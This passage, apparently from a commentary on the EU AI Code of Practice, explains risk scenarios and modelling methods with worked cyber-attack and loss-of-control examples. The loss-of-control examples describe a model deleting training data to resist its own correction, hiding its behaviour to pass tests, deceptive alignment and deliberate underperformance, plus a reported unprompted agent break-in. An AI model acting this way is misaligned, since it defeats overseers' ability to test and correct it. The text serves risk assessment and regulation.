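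This evidence is stronger for a technology with a long record than for a new AI model, which has no record of its own and to which its predecessors' records may not apply. The "other" category should therefore carry more weight for AI than the absence of past disasters suggests. Providers can allow for it in the safety margin under Measure 4.1, which must take account of the assessment's limitations.

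Experts on nuclear waste have worked on the same problem for decades. Tosoni, Salo and Zio (2018), in *Scenario Analysis for the Safety Assessment of Nuclear Waste Repositories*, distinguish completeness (analysing everything) from comprehensiveness (analysing enough to judge safety conclusively). They find no accepted test of comprehensiveness beyond general statements, such as that all relevant scenarios must be examined. The Finnish nuclear regulator found the approach for a planned repository at Olkiluoto partly lacking in comprehensiveness. If that field has no agreed test, the AI Office can hardly demand proof that a signatory's scenarios are comprehensive, but it can ask how the signatory chose them.

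Tosoni and colleagues suggest that one possible test is to cover every scenario in which a safety barrier misses its performance target, for instance because the material around the waste gets too hot. A signatory could try to cover every way harm could exceed the level it accepts. This would work if its acceptance criteria described harm, but the Code allows tiers that describe only capabilities, so many signatories may have no limit on harm to work back from.

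A grid of actors, targets and vectors is more practical. Murray and colleagues found 560 such combinations for cyber-attacks. They removed the unrealistic ones, favoured those with historical precedents, and looked for cases in which AI makes attackers more capable, makes attacks more frequent or makes something new possible. Cyber experts then checked their choices.

The Code's description of harmful manipulation supplies two dimensions of such a grid, the targets (large populations and high-stakes decision-makers) and the means (persuasion, deception and personalised targeting). Adding four kinds of actor, such as foreign states, political consultancies, companies and extremist groups, gives 24 combinations. A model might also manipulate people without instructions, and including this case brings the total to 30. The signatory could then merge combinations that involve the same steps and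 face the same defences, drop the implausible ones, and write full scenarios for perhaps five or six. Its reasons for each omission would be its best answer if it were accused of choosing only convenient cases.

The historical filter needs care because it favours familiar scenarios. Murray and colleagues, writing in December 2025, concede this but think it may be justified for the next 12 months, when new kinds of scenario probably make up a small part of the risk. Within that period, in July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. One incident doesn't show that the filter is wrong in general, but it would remove nearly every loss-of-control scenario because loss of control has so little history.

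The search method also affects what a signatory finds. Kaplan describes working forwards from initiating events and backwards from end states. Working backwards from the end state "nobody can shut the model down" leads to questions about backups, reviewers and dependent customers that might not occur to someone who started from the model's capabilities. Kaplan also borrows a question from a Russian theory of invention, "If I wanted to make something go wrong, how could I do it?" Asking outsiders also helps, because many workshop methods favour consensus over diversity, as Tosoni and colleagues note.

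### What else in the Code depends on scenarios

Several longer provisions rely on Measure 2.2. Under Appendix 3.2, evaluators must at least match the "misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario" in their ability to get the most out of a model. For the referendum scenario, they would have to build something like the consultancy's automated chat system. If the actor were a foreign intelligence service, they would have to go much further, for instance by retraining the model for the purpose. A signatory that wrote scenarios only about amateurs would lower this requirement for its own tests, but the appendix would still require at least state-of-the-art techniques.

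Loss of control scenarios have no misuse actor to match, so the other requirements of Appendix 3.2 matter more. Evaluators must reproduce the expected context of use, including access to tools, and minimise the risk that the model deceives them. In the retraining example, a test in an ordinary chat window would not reproduce that context, because the danger comes from access to training data.

Risk modelling must "build on" the scenarios, so any gap in them tends to carry over into the models. If no manipulation scenario involves private conversations, for example, even an excellent modelling method may cover only public posts. Measure 3.3 reduces this danger by also requiring signatories to take into account other evidence, such as the results of evaluations and monitoring.

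Scenarios also help determine how much scrutiny a new model receives. Under Appendix 2.2, a signatory may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for a given risk. The signatory then need not arrange independent external evaluations for that risk before release or give outside evaluators free access afterwards. One condition is that the signatory does not reasonably foresee any "materially different" scenario.

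Suppose a new version of the consultancy's model can also speak on the telephone in a natural voice. Someone could use it to call a minister while posing as a colleague, which involves a different target, different steps and different defences. A detailed set of scenarios would make it clear that this is new. Vague scenarios could save a signatory work, because hardly anything would count as new if the existing scenario were "a malicious actor uses the model to spread disinformation". Appendix 2.2 limits this advantage with two more conditions. The new model must score at most negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks, and there must be no known difference between the models that is likely to increase the risk materially. The new model would probably fail the second condition because of its voice, even if the scenarios were poor.

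In its Model Report, the signatory must also name the foreseeable conditions under which its case for release would no longer hold (Measure 7.2). It can draw these from the starting conditions of its scenarios, such as a reseller that stops checking its customers or a company that gives the model access to its own training data.

These links suggest a minimum content for scenarios, although Measure 2.2 does not specify one. A misuse scenario that does not indicate the actor's skill is hardly "appropriate", because evaluators could not apply Appendix 3.2 to it. Nor is one without steps, because it provides no basis for the modelling. The AI Office could reasonably reject either. It would have a weaker case against a signatory that wrote two short scenarios for a minor risk and ten long ones for biological weapons, because recital (c) calls for scrutiny in proportion to the risk.

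## Modelling the pathway from model to harm

A scenario follows one course of events to one harm, while a risk model covers the pathways to harm more fully, including the points where a safeguard could stop them and the ways one event makes another more likely. Measure 3.3 of the Code requires signatories to model each identified risk using at least state-of-the-art risk modelling methods. They must build on the scenarios they have already written and take into account at least the information from risk identification and from the rest of the analysis, such as model evaluations.

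The duty to build on scenarios connects scenario writing with risk estimation. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that analysts frequently do the two in separate projects, so they measure what they have data for and may miss what drives the harm. A signatory can still go beyond its scenarios, for example by adding how an attacker would respond if one of the defences worked.

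New evidence can change the structure of a risk model as well as the likelihood of a step. In the Hugging Face break-in, supposedly isolated agents exchanged messages. A signatory whose risk model assumes that each copy of an AI acts alone would therefore have to add a pathway in which copies coordinate.

Measure 3.3 does not require numbers. Samwald and colleagues define systemic risk modelling as a structured process for specifying pathways, and estimation is a separate duty under Measure 3.4. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) uses "risk modelling" more broadly to mean scenario building and risk estimation combined, which covers Measures 2.2, 3.3 and 3.4. A signatory that adopts a published method should therefore work out which part of it meets which Measure.

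Murray and colleagues argue that a risk model is useful even before anyone adds numbers. It can show that two capabilities are dangerous together even when neither is worrying alone, and it helps evaluators decide what to test next.

### Why the Code uses "risk modelling"

Many developers call risk modelling "threat modelling", and the Code's glossary acknowledges that people often use the two terms interchangeably. The drafters chose "risk modelling" because "threat modelling" has a specific meaning in cybersecurity, where it refers to working out who might attack a system and how. Jackson and colleagues mention two methods for doing this, STRIDE and PASTA, which help analysts break an attacker's behaviour into steps.

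Touzet and colleagues treat threat modelling as a subcategory of risk modelling in which the pathway usually includes an adversary who intends harm, though they note that some sources also use the term for threats without an adversary. The narrower meaning would fit most CBRN, cyber and manipulation scenarios. It would fit loss of control poorly and leave out accidents, which the Code's description of CBRN risk expressly includes.

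The two terms can also differ in what the analyst is trying to protect. A security team normally protects its own company's systems. If it applied its usual practice to an AI model, it might describe only how outsiders could steal the model. That work would help with the Code's security duties under Commitment 6, but Measure 3.3 is about harm from the model, most of which falls on people outside the company.

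### What the main methods show and miss

To build a fault tree, the analyst starts with a harmful event and works backwards to its causes. An AND gate joins causes that are all necessary, and an OR gate joins causes any one of which is enough. Suppose the event is a cyber-attack that closes a hospital. The attackers need the model's help, which they can get by bypassing its safeguards or by stealing a copy. They also need a way into the hospital's network, either through a software flaw or by deceiving an employee. The hospital's backups must also fail.

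This tree has 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 "minimal cut sets", the smallest combinations of causes that produce the event. Failed backups are in all four, so reliable backups would block every route in the tree, while fixing the software flaw would block only two.

An ordinary fault tree shows which causes combine, but not in what order or how quickly. It also treats each cause as either present or absent, which suits a broken valve better than an AI model that gives half-correct advice. The analyst also has to know the harmful event in advance. Jackson and colleagues note that traditional methods assume analysts can identify most failures beforehand, whereas large language models can fail in ways that hide the errors.

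An **event tree** works forwards from one initiating event and splits at each safeguard, depending on whether it works. It shows the order of events and the different degrees of harm that can follow from that event. However, each tree has only one initiating event, the safeguards come in a fixed order, and a safeguard that partly works is hard to represent.

Engineers often combine event trees, which show the sequence of events, with fault trees, which show why a particular safeguard might fail. According to Jackson and colleagues, the American *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 was the first large-scale use of both methods to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure in a complex system.

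A bow-tie diagram puts a critical event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right, with safeguards on both sides. It is easy to read and shows which safeguards prevent the event and which limit the damage. In an example from Touzet and colleagues, the critical event is humans losing effective control of a powerful AI agent. The causes include deceptive alignment, meaning that the AI only appears to share its developers' goals. The preventive safeguards include red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour.

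The example also illustrates a weakness of the method, because a simple bow-tie doesn't show when a cause could defeat the safeguard drawn next to it. Here, deceptive alignment could defeat red teaming by making the AI behave well during the tests. The example also lists human oversight among the safeguards that limit the damage after humans have already lost effective control.

**Attack-path models** list the steps an attacker must complete, from gaining access to causing damage. They are good at showing bottlenecks. Murray and colleagues describe an analysis by Rodriguez and others that classed a step as a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the attack's total resources. If an attack takes 100 working days, AI that removes a 30-day step helps the attacker far more than AI that removes a five-day step.

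Murray and colleagues avoid steps whose outcome would change the attacker's path. This keeps their models manageable and makes estimation easier, but it can hide how attackers adapt. In the referendum example, a chain that included "keep the fake accounts running" would end when the platform deleted them, even though the consultancy might switch to phone calls. The analyst could use a broader step, such as "reach the voters", or draw a separate chain for phone calls. Jackson and colleagues add that the established cybersecurity frameworks assume human attackers with fairly stable characteristics and do not account for AI systems that attack on their own.

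A **Bayesian network** is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, in which the probability of each variable depends on those that point to it. One variable can affect several others, so the network can show how a model's tendency to hide mistakes weakens both human review and testing. Jackson and colleagues describe a proposal to use such a network to judge whether an AI-enabled cyber threat has crossed a level that should trigger a response, such as a pause in deployment. The network includes both attacks and defences.

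The arrows in a standard network cannot form a loop, so the network cannot directly show attackers and defenders reacting to each other over time. Networks also quickly become unwieldy. A yes-or-no variable that depends on three other yes-or-no variables needs eight probabilities, and one that depends on ten needs 1,024. A signatory could draw the arrows without filling in the probabilities, which would at least record which events share a cause.

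### A loss-of-control pathway as an event tree

An analyst can draw the retraining scenario as an event tree. The initiating event is that some copies of the model delete the training examples that would teach the next version to stop when told. Four safeguards follow, and the sequence reaches each one only if those before it have failed:

| Safeguard | If it works | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Human reviewers check a sample of the changes | They restore the examples, and the retraining goes ahead | The new version keeps the unwanted behaviour |
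| 2. The company tests the new version before release | It delays the release and retrains the model | It releases a version that ignores instructions to stop |
| 3. The company monitors the model after release | It withdraws the version while few customers depend on it | Other firms build the version into payment and logistics software |
| 4. Operators try to stop the software when a fault occurs | They succeed, and services are interrupted for a while | Nobody can stop or correct the model, and payments and deliveries fail |

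A tree with four safeguards could have up to 16 paths, but this one has only five because a safeguard that works ends the sequence. The path on which all four fail clearly ends in loss of control as the Code describes it. People are also harmed on the path where only the last safeguard works, and a signatory that looked only at the worst outcome would miss that harm.

A small fault tree can explain why the first safeguard might fail. Either the reviewers never see a suspicious change, or they see one and take it for routine cleaning. If they check a random 1% of changes and the deletions are spread over 50 changes, they have about a 40% chance of seeing at least one deletion. Checking 5% would raise this to about 92%. Checking more changes would not help with the second cause, because a reviewer who mistakes a deletion for routine cleaning will still let it through.

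A model that hides its behaviour could defeat the first three layers of protection in the table together, so the four layers are not fully separate. The analyst can account for this by drawing one tree for a model that hides its behaviour and another for a model that doesn't. The safeguards should look much stronger in the second tree, and the difference shows how much the company's case depends on the model not hiding its behaviour.

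### What STPA would add

An analyst who uses system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) looks at how people and machines control each other. The method has four main stages:

1. The analyst decides which losses to prevent.
2. The analyst draws who controls what, through which instructions, and what feedback each controller receives.
3. The analyst looks for unsafe control actions. A controller may fail to give a necessary instruction, give a harmful one, give it at the wrong time, or stop it too soon.
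4. The analyst works out how each unsafe action could come about.

Touzet and colleagues apply the method to a company's system for controlling what its model tells users. In their example, an automated policy checker approves a disguised request for a biological laboratory protocol, and the human who could override it acts too late.

In the retraining example, the training team instructs the copies, the copies prepare the data, and the data shape the next version. The team's feedback consists of the copies' reports and the reviewers' small sample. STPA would show that most of what the team knows about the correction comes from the model the team is trying to correct. This is unsafe even if no component breaks. For example, the reviewers could check exactly the 1% they were told to check, and the copies could interpret their changes to the data as following an instruction to remove poor examples.

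The event tree covers operators trying and failing to stop the software, but not managers who could withdraw the model and hesitate because thousands of firms depend on it. The developer may also have no authority over a logistics company that runs the model in its own software. STPA would identify both problems because it requires the analyst to consider missing and late instructions from every controller.

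The method also represents feedback loops, whereas an event tree follows the sequence only once. After a failed correction, the flawed new version helps prepare the data for the next attempt, which makes another failure more likely. The company could conclude from the STPA diagram that a model must not prepare the data for its own correction without an independent check. It could also agree with customers in advance who may order a shutdown and how their services would continue without the model.

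STPA does not produce probabilities or rank the problems it finds, so a signatory would still need another method for its estimate. The analyst must also allow for the possibility that a deceptive model might adapt its outputs to what operators expect. This is unusual in industrial systems, where a faulty sensor gives wrong readings but doesn't tailor them to the operators. STPA is also less suited to scenarios about outside attackers, because nobody in the diagram controls them. For loss of control, combining an event tree with STPA seems better than using either alone.

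### How propensities enter a pathway

A capability is something a model can do, while a propensity is something it tends to do. In the retraining example, the model's propensity to resist changes to its goals helps start the pathway.

A propensity can also weaken a safeguard, usually in combination with a capability. To pass the company's tests while keeping the unwanted behaviour, the new version must be able to recognise a test and must tend to behave differently when it does. A fault tree would join these two conditions with an AND gate, because a model that met only one of them would probably fail the tests. A signatory that measured only capabilities would not know whether the model had this tendency.

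The same propensity can reduce one risk and increase another. A model that tends to invent facts may mislead a novice who wants to make a weapon, but it could also cause an accident in a legitimate laboratory that relies on it for safety instructions. Analysts therefore need to model a propensity's effect at a particular step of a particular pathway, because a single reliability score would not show whether it raises or lowers the risk.

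Propensities are harder to measure than capabilities. One success can show that a model has a capability, but a propensity's importance depends on how often and under what conditions it appears. If evaluators see no deletions in 1,000 test tasks, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. Over two million daily tasks, that would be up to 6,000 deletions a day. This limit assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model doesn't recognise that it is being tested.

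The Code requires signatories to try to bring out a model's propensities as well as its capabilities during evaluations. These tests help find the conditions under which a tendency appears, but they may overstate how often it appears in ordinary use. The pathway should therefore include those conditions, for example "when the model can edit training data and knows that the data will change its goals".

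A pathway that begins with a propensity leaves out where the propensity came from. Touzet and colleagues show how to trace its origin with failure mode and effects analysis, in which the analyst examines the parts of a system one at a time. In their example, the part is the training that aligns a model with human wishes, the failure is deceptive alignment, and the cause is that training rewards outputs that trick human reviewers. Developers can address this cause before any of the later safeguards come into play.

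### What "state of the art" can mean in a young field

Measure 3.3 sets a higher standard than Measure 2.2, which requires "appropriate" scenarios. A signatory cannot meet this higher standard merely by copying its competitors. The exception in recital (a) for less advanced methods applies to appropriate measures, and Measure 3.3 has no equivalent. The proportionality principle in recital (c) probably affects how much detail a signatory needs. A short event tree might be enough for a minor risk, while a major one might need a much larger analysis, but both would have to use sound, current methods.

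Jackson and colleagues, whose paper draws on a workshop with 22 experts, find no consensus on the state of the art or best practice in AI risk modelling. Researchers also do not agree on which kind of diagram suits which kind of AI risk. If two teams model the same scenario with different structures, even comparing their results is difficult.

The Code's definitions add to the problem because it is unclear what the state of the art should go beyond if providers have not yet accepted any method as best practice. *Global AI Governance Overview* describes the state of the art as "current best practices", which is simpler but contradicts the glossary and would let companies set the standard themselves. The European Union (2025) says the Chapter outlines "concrete state-of-the-art practices", but Measure 3.3 names no methods.

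One response is to borrow from industries with longer experience. Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations all combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with estimates of how likely other harms are. Mature sectors often make modelling mandatory and align it with international standards. Recital (d) of the Chapter supports this approach by recognising that signatories may be able to rely on international standards as far as these cover the Chapter's provisions.

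Borrowing methods from other fields provides a minimum but doesn't settle where the forefront is. Jackson and colleagues argue that engineers can specify and limit the ways a reactor might fail, whereas a general-purpose model has open-ended abilities and is used in open-ended settings. A signatory that copied a nuclear fault tree without adapting it would be using a method that works well for a different problem. Researchers have begun to publish adaptations for AI. One, by Wisakanto and others, traces pathways forwards from a model's capabilities, knowledge and affordances and backwards from the harms. Murray and colleagues consider it systematic but warn that it may produce an overwhelming number of scenarios.

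This literature is still small, and its sources are not independent. Malcolm Murray and Henry Papadatos, both of SaferAI, co-authored all three of the papers by Murray et al., Touzet et al. and Jackson et al. Agreement between the papers is therefore weaker evidence of a consensus in the field than it appears.

Inadequate methods are easier to identify than the best one. Touzet and colleagues and Jackson and colleagues agree with Murray and colleagues that capability tests alone do not measure risk. They also reject safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) as a substitute for risk modelling, because a safety case is meant to support a conclusion and does not aim to cover all the pathways to harm. The AI Office could therefore find that a list of benchmark scores and thresholds fails to meet Measure 3.3 without first deciding which method is best.

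Measure 10.1 requires signatories to record their reasons, which makes the standard easier to apply. For the retraining pathway, a signatory might explain that it chose an event tree to show the order of the safeguards, added STPA because of the feedback loop, and decided against a Bayesian network because it had too little evidence to fill one in. Officials could assess these reasons even if they had no preferred method. If the signatory had used only an event tree and could not explain how it dealt with concealment, officials could identify that as a specific fault.

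This arrangement has limits. The Model Report must describe the results of the modelling, but the AI Office receives the reasons for choosing the method only if it asks for them. A company with good lawyers might also write a persuasive defence of a poor method.

The AI Office could reduce the uncertainty by issuing guidance, since recital (i) requires signatories to interpret the Chapter in accordance with any guidance the Office gives on the AI Act. The simplest form would be a list of approved methods, but it could quickly become outdated. If every provider adopted the listed methods, they would become best practice, and the state of the art is by definition beyond best practice. A fixed list would also conflict with the Code's aim of encouraging new methods, since under recital (f) alternatives that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently should count as advancing the state of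 the art.

The Office would probably do better to describe what a risk model must be able to represent. For loss of control, that could include safeguards that fail together, feedback loops, late decisions by people, and propensities as well as capabilities. Signatories could then choose any method or combination of methods that covers these features, and the Office could add to the list as research progresses.

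## Putting numbers on a risk model

Measure 3.4 of the Code requires signatories, after modelling how each identified risk could lead to harm, to estimate how probable and how severe that harm would be. They must use at least state-of-the-art estimation methods and take into account what they learned during identification and analysis, along with their information on serious incidents.

The estimate can be qualitative, semi-quantitative or quantitative, and it can take the form of a score, a matrix, a probability distribution or another adequate format. Samwald and colleagues give three examples: a single word, such as "moderate" or "critical"; a pair of words, such as "unlikely" for probability and "high" for impact; and a pair of ranges, one in per cent and one in euros. They do not define "semi-quantitative", which usually refers to ordered bands with rough numerical limits. Murray and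 colleagues describe one such proposal by Wisakanto and others, who combine severity and likelihood bands in a matrix with ten levels.

All these formats lose information. If one reader takes "unlikely" to mean 2% a year and another takes it to mean 20%, they disagree tenfold about the risk without noticing. A probability of 1–10% a year combined with damage of €100 million to €1 billion is clearer, but the expected loss could still be anything from €1 million to €100 million a year.

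A signatory may choose the format of its risk estimate and write "moderate" in its Model Report, but it must reach that estimate by a state-of-the-art method, so a manager's impression would not be enough.

The estimate may still have little influence on the decision to release a model. Since risk tiers need only describe capabilities, a company could estimate large damage and still approve a model that falls below the critical tier. The company would have to consider the estimate and justify its conclusion in the Model Report, but no rule sets a limit on the estimated damage.

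### A cyber-attack in figures

For misuse, Murray and colleagues calculate risk as a product:

expected annual damage = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × damage per success

In an example with invented figures, ten criminal groups each attempt four ransomware attacks a year, in which they lock a company's files and demand payment. To succeed, they must enter the network, spread through it, and lock both the files and the backups. Half of the attempts complete the first step, 40% of those complete the second, and 25% of those complete the third, so 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 5% succeed. The forty attempts therefore produce two successful attacks a year on average. At €5 million each, the expected damage is €10 million a year.

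Now suppose the groups can use an advanced AI model. Five more groups join in, each group makes six attempts, and every step becomes easier:

| Input | Without AI | With AI | Multiplied by | Share of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | 15 | 1.5 | 24% |
| Attempts per group per year | 4 | 6 | 1.5 | 24% |
| Entering the network | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 11% |
| Spreading through it | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 13% |
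| Locking files and backups | 0.25 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 28% |
| Damage per success | €5 million | €5 million | 1 | 0% |
| Expected annual damage | €10 million | €54 million | 5.4 | 100% |

The shares are based on the logarithms of the increases because the inputs multiply. Attacks become 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times as frequent and 1.2 × 1.25 × 1.6 = 2.4 times as likely to succeed, which together multiply the damage by 2.25 × 2.4 = 5.4. A company that tested only whether its model makes an attack more likely to succeed would estimate the damage at €24 million and miss more than half of it.

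The expected damage depends on the probability of the last step. If companies kept their backups offline, so that this probability stayed at 0.25 despite the AI, the expected damage would be about €34 million. If the AI raised the probability to 0.6, the expected damage would be €81 million.

A 10% change in any input changes the result by 10%, so the most uncertain inputs add the most uncertainty to the estimate. If the true value for the last step is between 0.3 and 0.5, the damage is between €40.5 million and €67.5 million. If the number of groups is between 10 and 40, the damage is between €36 million and €144 million. Research on the number of groups would therefore narrow the estimate more than research on the last step, although the last step contributes more to the rise.

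An average also doesn't show how bad a single year could be. If each attempt succeeds or fails independently, the chance that damage exceeds €25 million in a year is about 1.4% without AI and about 97% with it. This is closer to the Code's example, which pairs a percentage with an amount in euros.

The €54 million estimate is based on every group having full use of the model. If safeguards kept half of the attackers from using the model, and those attackers behaved as they would without AI, the estimate would be €32 million. A signatory needs both numbers because Measure 7.3 requires the Model Report to compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers elicit the model's full capabilities.

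### Six steps to the inputs

Multiplying the inputs to a risk model is easy, but finding inputs good enough to use is hard. Murray and colleagues published a six-step method for this in December 2025.

The analyst chooses scenarios from the grid of actors, targets and types of attack, then divides each scenario into parameters. Murray and colleagues separate the number of actors from the number of attempts because AI could attract new attackers, speed up existing ones, or both. When an attacker can try two routes, Murray and colleagues calculate the chance that at least one succeeds. If deceiving an employee works 30% of the time and exploiting a software flaw works 40% of the time, that chance is 1 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 58%, assuming the two are independent.

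In the third step, the analyst estimates each parameter for a world without useful AI, from historical rates, case studies and expert review. To test whether reviewers check the numbers, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to one cybersecurity expert, along with the reasons for them. He objected to all three, which suggests that he was not simply approving what he received, though the test involved only one reviewer.

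The fourth step is to choose measurable signs of what an AI can do. Incident reports on AI are still scarce, and findings from human trials or expert attempts to provoke a model apply only to the model tested and soon go out of date. Murray and colleagues therefore use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. They look for benchmarks that researchers trust, that resemble the steps in the scenario, and that the best models are still far from completing, and they rank the tasks by difficulty.

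The fifth step connects the benchmark to the parameters. For each of about five tasks of increasing difficulty, experts estimate what a parameter's value would be if that were the hardest task an AI could reliably solve. In the ransomware example, they might set the parameter for the last step at 0.28 for an AI that solves only the easiest task, 0.4 for the middle task and 0.6 for the hardest. If a signatory's tests show that the middle task is the hardest its model can reliably solve, it would use 0.4. For its next model, the signatory can repeat the tests and take the new value from the same scale without consulting the experts again.

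Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. The experts then discuss their reasons and estimate again. This is a version of the Delphi method, a way of collecting expert judgement in rounds.

In the last step, the analyst turns each answer into a probability distribution and combines the distributions by Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for every input, calculates the damage, and repeats this many times. Each run uses a single expert's answers for all the inputs, because an expert who is pessimistic about one step may be pessimistic about the others, and mixing experts would hide that correlation.

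For quantities such as damage, Murray and colleagues use a distribution whose average is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6. If damage per attack could range from €2 million to €20 million and is most likely to be €5 million, the average is €7 million, so using the most likely value would understate the risk.

Their simulation measures how unsure the experts are about the average damage. It leaves out luck, which makes some years worse than others even when the average is known. The calculation of the chance of exceeding €25 million included luck but treated every input as certain. A signatory that wants to state the probability of a very bad year needs to account for both luck and uncertainty about the inputs.

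### Nine models of cyber-attacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. It divides the attacks into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, and measures harm in US dollars.

They chose two of 24 cyber benchmarks. Cybench consists of 40 hacking puzzles from competitions, and BountyBench is built on 40 real software flaws that companies had paid outsiders to find. They rejected most of the others for using multiple-choice questions or relying on another AI to mark the answers.

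Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one scenario, ransomware against small companies. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine took part. Each expert needed to make 50 estimates, one for each of the scenario's ten parameters at five levels of difficulty. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers simulated experts by giving Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 five invented professional profiles and asking it to answer as each of them. One human specialist checked the results for implausible values.

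The researchers compared the baseline with an AI at the level of October 2025, which could solve 55% of Cybench tasks and 12.5% of BountyBench tasks. They also considered a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks.

- In seven of the nine scenarios, AI at the October 2025 level increased the expected damage, and phishing by amateurs increased most. An AI that solved everything increased it further.
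- No single factor explained the increases across the scenarios, although the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest.
- Among the steps of an attack, AI helped most with getting into a network, running malicious code, and causing the final damage, but the pattern varied widely.
- AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse.

In the other two scenarios, espionage by leading states and ransomware against large companies, the estimated risk fell with AI at the October 2025 level. In the espionage scenario, small decreases in several inputs combined into a large overall effect. The simulated experts reasoned that current tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. This is possible, but they also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline. For damage per attack, for example, replacing the range of €2–20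 million with €4–6 million would cut the average from €7 million to €5 million, even with the same most likely value. Part of the apparent fall is therefore probably a product of the method.

In the cyber study, Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They leave out new defences and assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI, because even leading models' safeguards can be bypassed. The estimates also describe AI from a year ago. A signatory could test a current model and look up the corresponding values, but once a model solves the hardest task in a benchmark, the scale can give only a minimum.

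### False precision

A figure such as €54 million looks more exact than its inputs, which are partly guesses. Readers may remember the number and forget the uncertainty around it. A company could also adjust several inputs slightly, each within a defensible range, until the total looked acceptable.

Murray and colleagues reply that words are no more certain than numbers and are harder to check. Almost any outcome fits a prediction that AI will increase damage "significantly", but a company that predicts a tenfold increase has good reason to review its model if damage hardly changes. Numbers also allow regulators to set limits on harm. American aviation rules, for example, require failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

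One of the group's models predicts that ransomware attacks per attacker will rise substantially once AI can solve all of BountyBench, enough for security companies to notice. This prediction would be hard to test. AI capabilities and criminal tactics change at the same time, and ransom payments can fluctuate sharply from year to year, so a rise would not prove the model right.

The argument for numbers is strongest when a signatory reports ranges and shows its inputs. An official who doubts the €54 million estimate can ask why the last step is 0.4, but could not ask this if the signatory had written only "high". Numbers are less reliable for rare disasters, because extreme events are hard for experts to estimate. If one successful attack in 100 caused €1 billion of damage instead of €5 million, the average damage per successful attack would rise to about €15 million, and the annual total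 would rise from €54 million to about €161 million. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably understates such risks and recommend modelling them separately.

### Unstable expert judgement

The human experts in the cyber study agreed reasonably well on probabilities but much less on quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack. They disagreed more about quantities as the hypothetical AI became more capable. One expert gave a value with AI that was a third of the baseline, and another gave identical estimates for every level of difficulty.

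Experts also differed in how well they judged their own uncertainty. An expert whose estimate is far from the group's average ought to give a wide range, in case the others are right. The correlation between distance from the average and width of range varied by expert, from 0.08 to 0.8.

Simulated experts are faster and cheaper than human experts, and their probabilities for the ransomware scenario were within 6% of the human ones on average. But their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Because the model multiplies its inputs, the human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk was in some places more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. If the human experts were more accurate, the eight scenarios that relied on simulated experts understate the risk.

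*Scalable Delphi* (2026) describes a way to test simulated panels against known answers. Its experiments ask AI models to estimate how often AI agents succeed at security benchmarks, including some published after the models' training data ended. This can show whether a simulated panel uses evidence sensibly, but not whether it is right about how benchmark success affects real attacks, because nobody knows the answer.

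The objection also applies to the alternatives, which depend on judgement too. A committee that rates a risk "moderate" makes the same guesses about attackers and damage without writing them down. Structured rounds at least show where experts disagree, and a signatory can base its safety margin on the more pessimistic experts. But a signatory that used its own model as the simulated expert would be relying on the model under assessment, which would be a poor choice, especially for loss of control.

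### Steps that depend on each other

Multiplying the probabilities of separate steps can give a badly wrong answer when the steps share a cause. In the ransomware example without AI, suppose that half of the attempts come from skilled groups, with success rates of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.45 at the three steps. The other half come from unskilled groups, with rates of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.05. The averages are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25, as before, and multiplying them gives 5%. The true success rate is about 14%, because the groups that get through the first step are mostly skilled ones, which are also more likely to succeed at the later steps. The expected damage would be €28 million instead of €10 million.

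Murray and colleagues address this by asking experts for conditional probabilities. The chance of completing the second step, among attackers who have completed the first, is 0.64 in this example. For the third step it is about 0.44, and 0.5 × 0.64 × 0.44 gives the right answer. This works only if experts keep the condition in mind, which is harder when an attacker has to repeat the same kind of step several times.

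Murray and colleagues also estimate the number of groups attempting attacks separately from the chance that an attack succeeds, although more groups will probably try if success becomes more likely. They warn that if evaluators fail to bring out a model's full abilities, or the model deliberately underperforms, all the parameters based on its benchmark scores will be too low. They expect this possibility would outweigh any other input if analysts included it.

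Shared causes matter even more for loss of control. Suppose each of the four safeguards in the retraining scenario fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all four fail once in 10,000 cases. If there is also a 5% chance that the model hides its behaviour well enough to defeat the first three safeguards every time, all four fail in about 0.5% of cases, roughly 50 times as often. This estimate depends almost entirely on the 5%, for which there is no historical rate. Saying so is more useful than presenting four figures that look solid.

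### What benchmark scores can support

The cyber study uses hacking benchmarks because the researchers had no suitable benchmark for deceiving people. Yet deception is central to phishing, the scenario in which they estimated the largest increase. The simulated experts justified the increase by noting that AI can write personalised messages. This is plausible, but a model's score on hacking puzzles is weak evidence of that ability. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues pointed to a similar gap in biology.

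The most widely used benchmarks offer even less to work with. *Bench-2-CoP*, published in August 2025, examined 194,955 questions from six benchmarks, including MMLU, a large set of exam questions, and BBQ, a test of social bias. The researchers used an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to decide which of the Code's capabilities and propensities each question tested. Its choices agreed well with those of human experts on a sample of 597 questions. They then added up the questions that bear on each specified risk:

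| Specified risk | Questions counted | Share of all questions | Questions on the most relevant capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
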